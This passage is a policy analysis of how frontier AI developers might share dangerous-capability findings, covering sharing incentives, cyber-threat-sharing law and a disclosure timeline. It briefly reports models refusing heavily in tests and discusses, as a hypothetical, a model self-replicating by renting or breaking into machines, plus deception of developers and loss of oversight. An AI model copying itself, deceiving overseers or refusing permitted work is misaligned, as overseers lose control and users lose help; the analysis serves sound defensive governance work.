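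Gordon and colleagues argue that members' fear of helping competitors makes free-riding worse, while Gal-Or and Ghose find that closer competition can encourage sharing. The effect of competition depends on how the shared information affects the rival. In Gal-Or and Ghose's main model, it raises demand for the rival's product. When they assume that it lowers the rival's cost on each sale, the rival can cut its price, and the incentive to share weakens. If one firm's sharing reduced demand for the other's product, neither would share at all.

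Developers seem to have weak incentives to share dangerous-capability findings. Sharing an elicitation method may help a rival improve its product cheaply. Customers may trust a developer more because it belongs to a network, but they can't see which members contribute, so a developer could earn that trust by joining while sharing nothing.

### A sharing game with six developers

In a hypothetical network of six developers, each holds one capability report per round. A developer that shares its report loses 4 units of value, mainly because rivals learn about its product. The developer gets 1 unit back, perhaps as advice on the finding, and each of the other five members gains 2.

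Each shared report raises the group's total by 7 (1 + 5 × 2 − 4) but leaves the sharer 3 worse off. The table shows one member's result for a single round.

| What the other five do | The member shares | The member withholds |
|---|---|---|
| All share | 7 | 10 |
| None share | −3 | 0 |

Withholding is better by 3 in both rows. If all six members withhold, each gets 0, although each could have had 7.

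Members have more reason to share if they will meet again. Suppose the network expels anyone who withholds, and let *d* be the value of the next round relative to this one. A member that always shares gets 7 now, 7*d* from the next round, 7*d*² from the one after and so on, for a total of 7/(1 − *d*). A member that withholds gets 10 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as withholding if 7/(1 − *d*) is at least 10, which requires members to value the next round at least 30% as much as this one.

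That threshold assumes the network always catches a member that withholds a finding. If it catches a withholder with probability *q* in each round, *d* must be at least 3/(3 + 7*q*), which is about 63% when *q* is a quarter and 81% when *q* is a tenth. This is a serious problem for capability findings, because other members cannot easily tell a developer that is hiding a result from one that has none. A round might also last as long as it takes to develop a new model, and a developer that expects its next model to put it far ahead may care little about what rivals could tell it by then.

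A developer that is already ahead is harder to keep as a member. Suppose Corvid, the invented developer from earlier examples, leads the other five and gains only 0.5 from each of their reports. Even when everybody shares, it receives 2.5 from the others' reports and 1 from its own but gives up 4, a net loss of 0.5 a round. Corvid would be better off outside the group, so the threat of expulsion would not deter it. But the others would lose its reports, which are worth 10 to them in total.

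The other five members could pay Corvid to share. A payment of 0.5 a round would cover its loss, but Corvid would still do better by staying in the network and withholding, which earns it 2.5. A payment of 3 for each report would remove that incentive, and each of the five would pay 0.6 for a report worth 2.

### Participation in Automated Indicator Sharing

Early evidence of members' behaviour was limited but discouraging. Gordon and colleagues cited a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said theirs told an ISAC.

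AIS has a much longer record. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2016 so companies and government bodies could share machine-readable indicators of compromise. CISA runs it, and participation is voluntary and free. The department's inspector general (DHS OIG) audits the system every two years. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives most of the figures below, and the 2016 indicator count comes from an earlier audit.

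| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

Membership grew, but few participants shared indicators, and almost all the others only received them. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) reports that 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017 and 9 of 252 did so in 2018.

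The totals depended heavily on one or two sources. The number of indicators fell sharply in 2022 after a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million of them stopped contributing. It recovered in 2024 mainly because of one private company, which joined in March and accounted for 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. That company is a security platform that passes on data from its clients, so its indicators may have come from more than one organisation. Even so, most of the recovery could be lost if the company left.

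The counts are uncertain. CISA said indicators had risen by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) could not validate that figure. A high count also does not mean the indicators are useful. When auditors asked 17 participants about the indicators from 2017 and 2018, 11 said they lacked the context needed to decide what to do. Six had to add information from other sources, and only five called the programme effective or helpful.

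The lack of contributors may have causes other than free-riding. CISA had no dedicated staff for AIS in 2017 and 2018, and the AIS manager's time on the programme fell from 50% to 20%. Some participants had incompatible file formats, and some wanted training in how to send information back. The later fall in membership may overstate the decline in use, since the table counts only direct connections. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) notes that federal agencies also received AIS data indirectly through another CISA service.

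The members who remain may value the system. The auditors approached 135 participants for the 2025 audit, and ten gave feedback. All ten were private organisations, and those the auditors interviewed found the system useful. But satisfied participants may have been more likely to reply.

### How much shared information adds

A large membership can also produce information that defenders already have. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community with over 4,000 members. The coalition published a public blocklist of malicious web domains, but it mostly collected information from existing industry sources.

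The community's selection method kept false alarms low but filled the list with ordinary threats such as phishing. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the list concerned COVID-19, but that part was the most useful, according to *Helping hands*. Existing detection systems already covered 25.1% of the COVID-related domains when the community listed them, compared with 58.4% of all the domains on the list. A narrow group that collects what nobody else is looking for may therefore add more than a broad one. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, because few outsiders can test an unreleased model.

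Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, asked whether shared data is plentiful, timely and accurate enough to help. They collected about 6 million items in the STIX format from ten public sources, covering October 2014 to April 2023. The sources produced an average of 2,063 unique items a day, while one testing institute records more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. The comparison is rough, because one item can help against many programs, but the gap is very large.

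How quickly information was shared varied by type. About 72% of malicious web addresses appeared in the shared data at least as early as on VirusTotal, a widely used scanning service. Signatures for recognising malicious files arrived much more slowly. These two types made up over 90% of the data, although companies say they place more value on deeper information, such as how an attacker operates. Only 0.09% of the indicators included a rule that software could use to detect an attack, and 19% of the entries describing attackers contained errors.

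People seem to share what is easy to produce. For AI developers, that would be a benchmark score without the test conditions. But the study covered public sources, and members of a closed group might share more. It also measured the data but not whether recipients stopped more attacks.

In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted program files containing network addresses that they could recognise later. They then watched which security vendors extracted the addresses and passed them on. Once the information spread, somebody almost always disrupted the threat. But some vendors shared only part of what they extracted, and others delayed sharing it by hours or days.

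Vendors have a commercial reason to withhold threat information. Jesus, Bains and Chang observe in *Sharing Is Caring* that threat feeds come almost entirely from specialised businesses, which would lose out if they published their insights fast enough to stop an attack. Galloway and colleagues' results suggest that this reluctance matters, because the information helps once it arrives.

### Reports about a common adversary

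Most of this evidence concerns outside attackers. Few AIS participants shared even that kind of information, and a developer has more reason to withhold capability findings because they reveal dangers in its own product. AI developers may therefore share even less than AIS participants did.

Model copying through adversarial distillation is closer to the ordinary security case. American developers have reportedly cooperated against it, although they compete for customers. A developer that notices a group of accounts collecting outputs in bulk can describe the pattern to its rivals without revealing what its next model can do. The rivals may then find the same group on their own systems and report back, much as the telecoms companies did with SIM boxes.

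The rivalry that Gordon and colleagues left out of their model also matters less here. A developer might gain customers if a rival suffered an embarrassing break-in, but it gains much less if someone copies the rival's AI model, because the copy could become a low-priced competitor to both.

In the sharing game, suppose the sharer loses 0.5 instead of 4 when it shares a report on copying, and the other numbers stay the same. The sharer now has a net gain of 0.5 whatever the others do, so the network doesn't need the threat of expulsion. Corvid would gain 3 a round if everybody shared, and probably more in practice, because its model is the strongest and so the most attractive to copy. A developer's cooperation against copying is therefore only weak evidence that it would share capability findings.

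Replication findings contain both kinds of information. Corvid might be willing to share the signs that cloud companies should look for, which help them detect any model that tries to copy itself, but keep its own model's score private.

Developers may gain more from sharing capability findings than they do in the game, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring tighter rules and public hostility for all of them. A developer therefore benefits when a rival uses its warning to make a model safer. If that raised the sharer's return from 1 to more than 4, sharing would leave it better off in a single round. The gain is uncertain and may come years later, while the competitive harm is immediate, so it would be unwise to rely on this motive alone.

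### Ways to make sharing pay

**Reciprocity rules** make access depend on contributions. The expulsion rule in the game is the strictest version, but it also cuts the offender off from safety warnings. Under a milder rule, every member would receive warnings, but only those that share would receive elicitation methods and detailed results. Suppose warnings account for a quarter of each report's value to recipients. A member that withholds its findings would then get 10 in the first round and 2.5 in each later one, compared with 7 per round for a member that always shares. Members do better by sharing if they value the next round at least 40% as much as the current one, a threshold not much higher than the 30% under expulsion.

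Both rules work only if the network can tell who is withholding. It could ask every member to report on each new model by a fixed date, even when the tests found nothing dangerous, so that a missing report would be noticed. A developer could still run weak tests and report a low score, so the report would need to describe how the developer tried to elicit the model's capabilities, and an outside evaluator might need to check some of the results. Economists have found the same difficulty in trade associations. Gordon and colleagues cite work showing that firms have an incentive to misstate their costs to other members unless the association charges them in a way that rewards honesty.

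It may also help if one member commits to sharing first. Gal-Or and Ghose find that when one firm does this, its rival shares more and both earn higher profits. Among AI developers, the best candidate may be a company slightly behind the leader, because it has less to lose from disclosure and more to learn from the others.

Fees encourage sharing only if they depend on it. FS-ISAC's dues don't, so a bank pays the same whether or not it reports. A network could instead charge each of the six developers 3 a round and pay 3 for each report. Developers would then gain nothing by withholding, and a slightly larger charge and payment would make sharing the better choice. But Corvid would pay 3, get 3 back and still lose 0.5, so it would leave unless it paid lower dues than the others. Charging larger firms more, as FS-ISAC does, could give the leader more reason to leave if it is also the largest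 developer.

Paying for each report would also reward quantity. A developer could split one finding into five reports, or submit bare scores that nobody can use, so the network's analysts would have to judge which reports deserved payment.

Gordon and colleagues propose a more precise scheme. Each member would pay for the losses that other members actually suffered, minus the losses expected if everyone shared and invested as they should. This would give each firm a reason to care about its partners' security as much as its own, and the charges would balance out on average if everyone did their part. But the network would have to know each firm's risks and losses. The victims of a model used for hacking would also often be hospitals or small businesses outside the network, and charges based on members' losses would give developers no reason to protect them.

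Anonymity makes sharing less risky but doesn't seem to be enough to make companies contribute. CISA needs a company's consent before naming it to other federal bodies, yet very few participants in its AIS program contributed. Full anonymity would make reciprocity impossible, because nobody could tell who had contributed. The operator could solve this by keeping a private record of contributions while removing names from the reports.

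Mandates need enforcement too. In January 2016, the White House directed federal agencies by memorandum to participate actively in AIS. The number of federal participants rose to 52 by 2020 but fell to 18 by 2024. In the game, if withholders were always caught, the fine would need to exceed 3 to make sharing the better choice. If they were caught only a quarter of the time, it would need to exceed 12.

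A duty to share results could also discourage developers from looking for them, since a company can't report what it never tested. Gordon and colleagues' model has a similar problem, in that firms that must share spend less on security. The effect on capability tests may be smaller, because a developer learns little about its own model from a rival's result. Developers would be more tempted to let others pay for expensive shared tools, such as AISI's simulated company network. A government institute can reduce that temptation by building such tests for everyone, and a mandate could require developers to run them as well as report the results.

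## Legal exposure and distrust between participants

A developer that would gain from sharing a finding may still hold back because of what rivals, courts or regulators could do with it. Suppose Corvid, the invented developer, tells five rivals that its unreleased model took over a simulated network in nine out of ten runs. The report could harm Corvid in four ways:

- Customers or antitrust officials could claim that the six companies were using safety reports to coordinate their product plans.
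- A hospital attacked with Corvid's model could sue and use the report as evidence that Corvid knew of the danger.
- A regulator could demand the report for an investigation.
- A rival could use it to time a competing release or to win over worried customers.

US law offers some protection against the first three, but Congress wrote most of those protections with outside attackers in mind. Against the fourth, Corvid would depend mainly on contracts, such as one containing the Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses.

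### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA but is separate from it. The U.S. Code gives companies these protections when they share covered information for cybersecurity purposes:

- Exchanging the information does not violate antitrust law.
- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over the sharing or receipt of it.
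- The government must withhold it from people who file public-records requests, and the company keeps its trade-secret rights.
- Agencies may use it only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity or preventing a specific threat of death. They may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, although it may inform new cybersecurity rules.

The Act also requires other companies to follow any lawful restriction the sharer sets on using the information. A TLP label may therefore have more legal force when the Act covers the information.

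These protections have limits. The protection against lawsuits covers only the act of sharing a report, so the hospital could still sue Corvid for releasing an unsafe model. When a company shares electronically with the government, this protection generally applies only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's process. A developer that emails a finding directly to the NSA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation may not be protected. The U.S. Code also doesn't protect exchanges of prices, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". A report that includes the release date of an unfinished model comes close to sharing such planning information.

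The Act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December, a date set by a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Its original term ended in September 2025, and it lapsed for six weeks that autumn and again for a few days around the start of February 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long extension has support in both parties, but Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is blocking it. Paul wants the bill to bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

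The lapses partly tested how much the Act matters. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* had warned that private exchange "may collapse" without it. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) found that sharing slowed in 2025 but did not collapse. The health sector's ISAC saw companies become less willing to share with the government, and some firms involved lawyers more often before sharing. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for security companies, told Roll Call that little had changed among existing participants, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That effect is more relevant to AI developers, most of whom have little history of sharing. The lapses are weak evidence of what a permanent expiry would do, because they were short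 and companies could expect Congress to renew the Act.

### Whether a capability score is a "cyber threat indicator"

The Act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Defensive measures detect, prevent or reduce a known or suspected threat. Under U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information needed to describe or identify any of several listed items, such as a security flaw, a method of exploiting one or "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm a system or its data.

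A capability score fits this definition poorly. It describes what a model could do, and the only attack involved took place on a test network with the owner's authorisation. The table shows how the definitions apply to the parts of Corvid's finding.

| Part of the finding | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a real product, with a working exploit | Yes | The list names both flaws and ways to exploit them |
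| Signs of attack taken from transcripts | Probably | Defenders can use them to identify a method of attack |
| Gaps in the model's safeguards | Unclear | A filter that refuses to help with hacking may not be a "security control" for an information system |
| Elicitation method | Probably not | It shows how to test a model, not how to attack a system |
| Score | Probably not | It describes an ability, and nobody has yet threatened a system with it |

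Opinions differ on how broadly lawyers could read the definitions. Daniel said there was a good argument that they cover much of what AI needs, but wanted Congress to update them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the Act does not cover current AI risks. Its authors have a reason to stress this gap, because their institute contributed to a bill that would fill it, but the Act's text supports their reading on bare scores. A cautious company lawyer would probably treat such a score as unprotected.

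Whether the Act covers a finding about self-replication could depend on how the model got the machines it copied itself to. If it broke into other companies' machines, the traces it left there would count as indicators. But a model that rented the machines with money it had earned might not have made any unauthorized effort to harm a system, so a report on it could fall outside the Act.

The definitions also exclude actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Someone who opens ordinary accounts to copy a model's outputs could claim to have violated only those terms. This may be one reason Daniel wants the Act to name distillation attacks.

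### CIPAC and its successor

For years, companies could also discuss threats with officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security ran until it dismantled the council in 2025. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the council's liability protections let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure.

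Its successor, ANCHOR-CI, opened about 15 months later. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the framework has an initial two-year term and four types of council. One type is for industries that span several sectors or fit none of the traditional ones. It could suit frontier developers while AI is not an officially designated sector.

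However, the filing that established ANCHOR-CI leaves out CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said industry leaders had counted on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. The 2015 Act could still protect developers who shared a flaw or an attack method at an ANCHOR-CI meeting, if they followed its rules. A discussion of what their next models can do would probably have neither protection. The planned AI-ISAC would have the same problem unless Congress gave it a safe harbor.

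### What the antitrust agencies have said

In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock to Cybersecurity* (2014) quotes its conclusion that properly designed sharing of threat information "is not likely to raise antitrust concerns". According to Inside Privacy's *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, the agencies reasoned that such information is usually very technical and unlike prices or business plans. They also thought sharing it was unlikely to help companies raise prices or reduce quality.

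This reasoning applies to some AI evaluation results better than others. Corvid's exploit and signs of attack are technical and reveal almost nothing about its business. Its score is technical too, but competitors can also learn from an unreleased model's score how good Corvid's next product will be. If all six developers exchanged such scores, each could judge whether it needed to hurry its own release or could wait. The same scores reveal much less once the models are on sale.

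The 2014 statement was also weaker than a law. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that it created no safe harbor. The statement described how two federal agencies would behave, but it did not bind the states or prevent private plaintiffs from suing. Congress passed the 2015 Act twenty months later.

Developers now have less general guidance than they had in 2014. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. Amato reports in *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments* that in February 2026 they asked the public for ideas for new ones. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants the agencies to restore the old presumption that a collaboration is lawful if its members hold no more than 20% of the market. That would do little to help the largest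 AI developers, whose combined share is probably far higher. ICLE also asks for a safe harbor for cybersecurity threat intelligence, while the free-market think tank CEI wants one for AI safety and security work.

The agencies have meanwhile sent mixed signals. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that collaborations that help competition are "not only permissible but also encouraged". But Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the department filed statements in two cases, one about turkey producers, involving an outside service that let companies compare their data. Sending reports through a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum therefore does not by itself make an exchange legally safe.

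Legal worries seem to have limited what developers discuss. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. ICLE cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation but were unsure what they could lawfully share. These companies would benefit from an exemption, and their rivalry, which Just Security acknowledges, also gives them a reason to say little. Just Security cites no case in which an agency acted against developers for sharing safety information. Legal uncertainty can still prevent conversations, because a researcher who has to wait for a lawyer's opinion may decide not to call a counterpart at another company.

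A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would extend the 2015 approach to AI. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act lists six kinds of risk, including help with offensive cyber weapons and substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. It would therefore cover hacking findings and probably many replication findings, whether or not anyone had attacked a system. A company relying on the act would need internal controls on other uses of what it received, and would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. This could be hard to prove for an elicitation method, which may improve a recipient's product as well as its tests.

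The bill would also let companies coordinate delays in releasing models if they notified the Justice Department first, which is likely to be more controversial than sharing. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the effort gained significance as Washington argued over AI safety. AI companies had also asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called that request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. The objection applies much less to a law that only lets companies exchange warnings. Lawfare suggests that the agencies could help without a new law by indicating that they would weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research case by case.

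### What developers must report

Some laws require developers to tell a government about serious incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows it, is due to take effect in January 2027. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | What triggers an incident report | Who receives it, and when | Confidentiality |
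|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, other catastrophic harm, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer outside a test | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents similar to California's | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | State records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets |
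| EU code of practice | Serious harm to people, property or infrastructure, or a serious security breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

Corvid's test result would not trigger any of these reports, because nobody suffered harm and the model did what the testers had asked. A real case of replication might trigger one, because the EU code counts a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems as a security breach, which the developer must report within five days.

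Developers also report capability findings to governments under other duties. California requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use, normally every three months. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers that sign the EU code give the AI Office a report with evaluation results, usually by the time of release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

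Developers must report to officials under these rules, but the reports arrive too slowly for some purposes. If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, a three-month wait for the next summary could use up about half of defenders' time to prepare. The rules also don't require developers to tell rivals, software vendors or hospitals, so a sharing network would still be useful.

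### Do reporting duties discourage sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if joining a sharing group exposes them to reporting duties. Critics of voluntary schemes reply that companies keep quiet about bad news when nobody requires them to report it. Both effects are plausible, and both could occur in the same company.

The Forum's argument does not apply directly to the three sets of rules above. In each, the duty depends on what happened or what the developer found, not on whether it told its rivals, so Corvid could not escape a duty by staying out of a group. Sharing could still raise Corvid's legal risk. If it failed to report an incident it had shared with the group, five other companies would know about the incident, and their copies of Corvid's message could become evidence.

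Legal protection has not been enough to make companies share. Automated Indicator Sharing operated under the 2015 Act's legal protections, yet very few of its participants contributed. The Act also does not authorize agencies to withhold indicators from companies that contribute none, so the system could not use reciprocity rules that might have helped. The Forum's warning about legal risk may be right, but removing that risk would not remove companies' other reasons for not sharing.

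The FTC's 2026 investigation shows that a regulator can ask for safety records without a reporting law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission had demanded documents from both companies over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly including material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

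Investigators could therefore still obtain a forum's records even if the forum had no reporting duties. The 2015 Act might not help much. It limits how agencies use indicators that companies give the government, but a subpoena covers documents in a company's own files. The Act also protects only lawful activities from enforcement.

Each side can cite the subpoenas to support its case. A company that expects investigators to read its messages has reason to write less down and send less to rivals, as the Forum would predict. But the FTC may have used its legal powers because what the companies had volunteered did not answer its questions. The subpoenas prove neither point. No public figures show whether sharing through the Forum fell after October, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The subpoenas also put developers in an awkward position, because the agency they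 want antitrust guidance from is investigating them.

A reporting duty triggered by the test result, whether or not the developer shares that result, would avoid the disincentive the Forum describes, but developers would still be tempted not to run the test.

### Trust between people and companies

Paice and McKeown's study of the energy sector and a comment in Chi's survey both suggest that people share more when they know who will receive their information. In *Incentives and Challenges for Information Sharing in the Context of Network and Information Security*, a 2010 study by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, practitioners ranked cost savings and the quality of the information above trust as reasons to take part. Trust may therefore matter less at first than the quality of the reports. But developers may need more trust to reveal dangers in their own products than to share information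 about attackers.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something closer to that in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published the results on the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

Anthropic and OpenAI each allowed the other to publish unflattering results about its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 put up little resistance to simulated requests for help with terrorist attacks and biological weapons. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in hallucination tests, and were more prone to some jailbreaks than OpenAI's models. Anthropic also reported that o3 was better aligned with safety goals than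 its own models, and admitted that its test setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish either statement if it only wanted to embarrass OpenAI.

The exercise covered only models that were already public, so neither company had to reveal what its next product could do. ICLE cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may explain this limit. Commercial secrecy would explain it equally well, and an antitrust safe harbor would not remove that motive. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can fairly examine each other's released models, but it gives little reason to expect them to share a dangerous finding before release.

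Trust can also break down inside a company. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement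 on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is right without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. If OpenAI is right, even safety staff may pass on restricted information, and other companies will want to know how a partner controls its staff. If the researchers are right, employees can lose their jobs over the conversations that outside evaluation depends on. Either way, staff at other developers now have a reason to get written permission before discussing a finding with an evaluator, which would slow informal sharing.

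Whistleblower law covers only part of this risk. The 2015 Act leaves existing protections in place. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or managers with the power to act, but it does not list independent evaluators among the protected recipients. A researcher who takes an alarming result to METR would therefore depend for protection mainly on the employer's policy and its contract with METR.

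## An arrangement fitted to hacking and replication findings

No single arrangement from computer security meets all the requirements for sharing a dangerous-capability finding. The finding should reach people who can act on it, with limits on its use and a date when the secrecy ends. The developer needs a reason to share and some protection from lawsuits, and someone outside the company should check the result.

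| Need | Labels such as TLP | Member networks | Coordinators | Reports required by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right recipients | Set how far information may go, but choose nobody | Reach members only | Choose recipients case by case | Reach officials only |
| Limits on use | Only if the originator adds a caveat | Contracts can set them, as the Frontier Model Forum's list does | Recipients get the details to help with a repair | Few, since a regulator may use a report for enforcement |
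| An end date | None | The Forum has published none | 45 days by default at CERT/CC | Deadlines for filing, and in California a public summary at release |
| A reason to contribute | None | Weak unless access depends on contributing | A patch, and credit for the finder | A legal duty |
| Legal cover | Little of their own | The 2015 Act covers flaws and signs of attack, but probably not scores | The 2015 Act covers flaws | Confidentiality rules |
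| Outside checking | None | The Forum has described none | Staff check flaws, not capability scores | Depends on whether officials can test the model |

A developer could combine these arrangements so that each covers a gap in the others. A label with caveats can limit use, a member network can reach rivals, and a coordinator can choose other recipients and set the end date. A government institute with access to the model can check the score. Giving developers a reason to contribute is the hardest part. Patches and credit reward people who report software flaws, but they do little for a developer that reports its own model's abilities.

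### A replication finding, day by day

Suppose Corvid, the invented developer, has joined the Forum and tests an unreleased model on a closed network. In 3 of 10 runs, the model completes the whole replication test by obtaining a second machine, copying its weights there and starting a working copy. In two of those runs it rents the machine with test money, and in the third it breaks into one.

By the Wilson method, 3 successes in 10 runs are consistent with a true success rate between 11% and 60%. A model outside a test could also make several attempts. With five independent attempts, a 30% success rate would give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, and even an 11% rate would give it a chance above 40%. Recipients therefore need to know the number of runs as well as the percentage, and an outside evaluator should begin by running the test more times. If 30 more runs produced nine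 more successes, the range would narrow to between 18% and 45%.

The table lists the steps for handling the finding, starting on the day the test ends. Steps marked "inference" in the last column are based on what recipients need and have no known precedent.

| Day | Who receives what | Terms | What the recipient does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corvid's safety and security staff: everything | Named staff only | Check that no copy left the test network and restrict access to the weights | Precedent: OpenAI's security measures for Astra |
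| 2 | A government testing institute: the model, score, tasks, elicitation method and transcripts | AMBER+STRICT, for testing only, no training | Repeats the test and enforces the dates | Precedent for testing before release; inference for enforcing the dates |
| 7 | Other Forum members: score, number of runs, type of task and hours of elicitation | AMBER+STRICT, for safety tests and safeguards only | Run a comparable test and report the result by day 30, even if the model fails | Precedent for the channel; inference for the duty to reply |
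| 10 | Cloud companies' security teams: signs that a model is obtaining machines to copy itself | AMBER+STRICT, named teams, for detection only | Search their own machines and tell the institute what they find | Precedent among telecoms companies; inference for AI |
| 14 | National cyber-defence agencies: score and likely time until other models match it | AMBER+STRICT until day 30 | Write advice for defenders | Precedent: the NCSC had advice ready when AISI published its Zero Energy result |
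| 30 | The public: the capability, score, test conditions and advice | CLEAR | Acts on the advice | Precedent for public warnings; inference for the fixed date |
| 180 | The institute: a reminder to review whatever is still private | A new label or a new review date | Decides with Corvid what to release | Inference from a proposal for public logs |

Nobody has tried the whole sequence, and the number of days is a judgement. The days count from the end of the test because waiting for the model's release could be too late. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge earlier, during development.

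The institute would receive a finding before rival developers do because test setups can contain mistakes, as AISI's did for Zero Energy. It would also enforce the dates, which the 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure would have had a new government office do. The institute could extend the public deadline once, to day 45, and would record the extension in a public log. Corvid could not extend the deadline alone, because a company that sets its own deadline can also waive it, as Anthropic did with some software flaws in 2026. But an institute that depends on developers for voluntary access may find it hard to refuse them an extension, so it should publish how often it grants them.

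Amazon, Google and Microsoft complicate the step on day 10 because they sell cloud computing and also build AI models. AMBER+STRICT would let Google's cloud security staff pass the signs to colleagues who train Gemini and need to know. Corvid should therefore name the receiving team in a caveat.

Corvid has the least legal protection on day 7, when it sends only a score. That protection would depend on the Forum's contract and on leaving out anything that resembles a product plan, such as a release date. The signs Corvid sends on day 10 are legally safer to share, at least those from the run in which the model broke into a machine.

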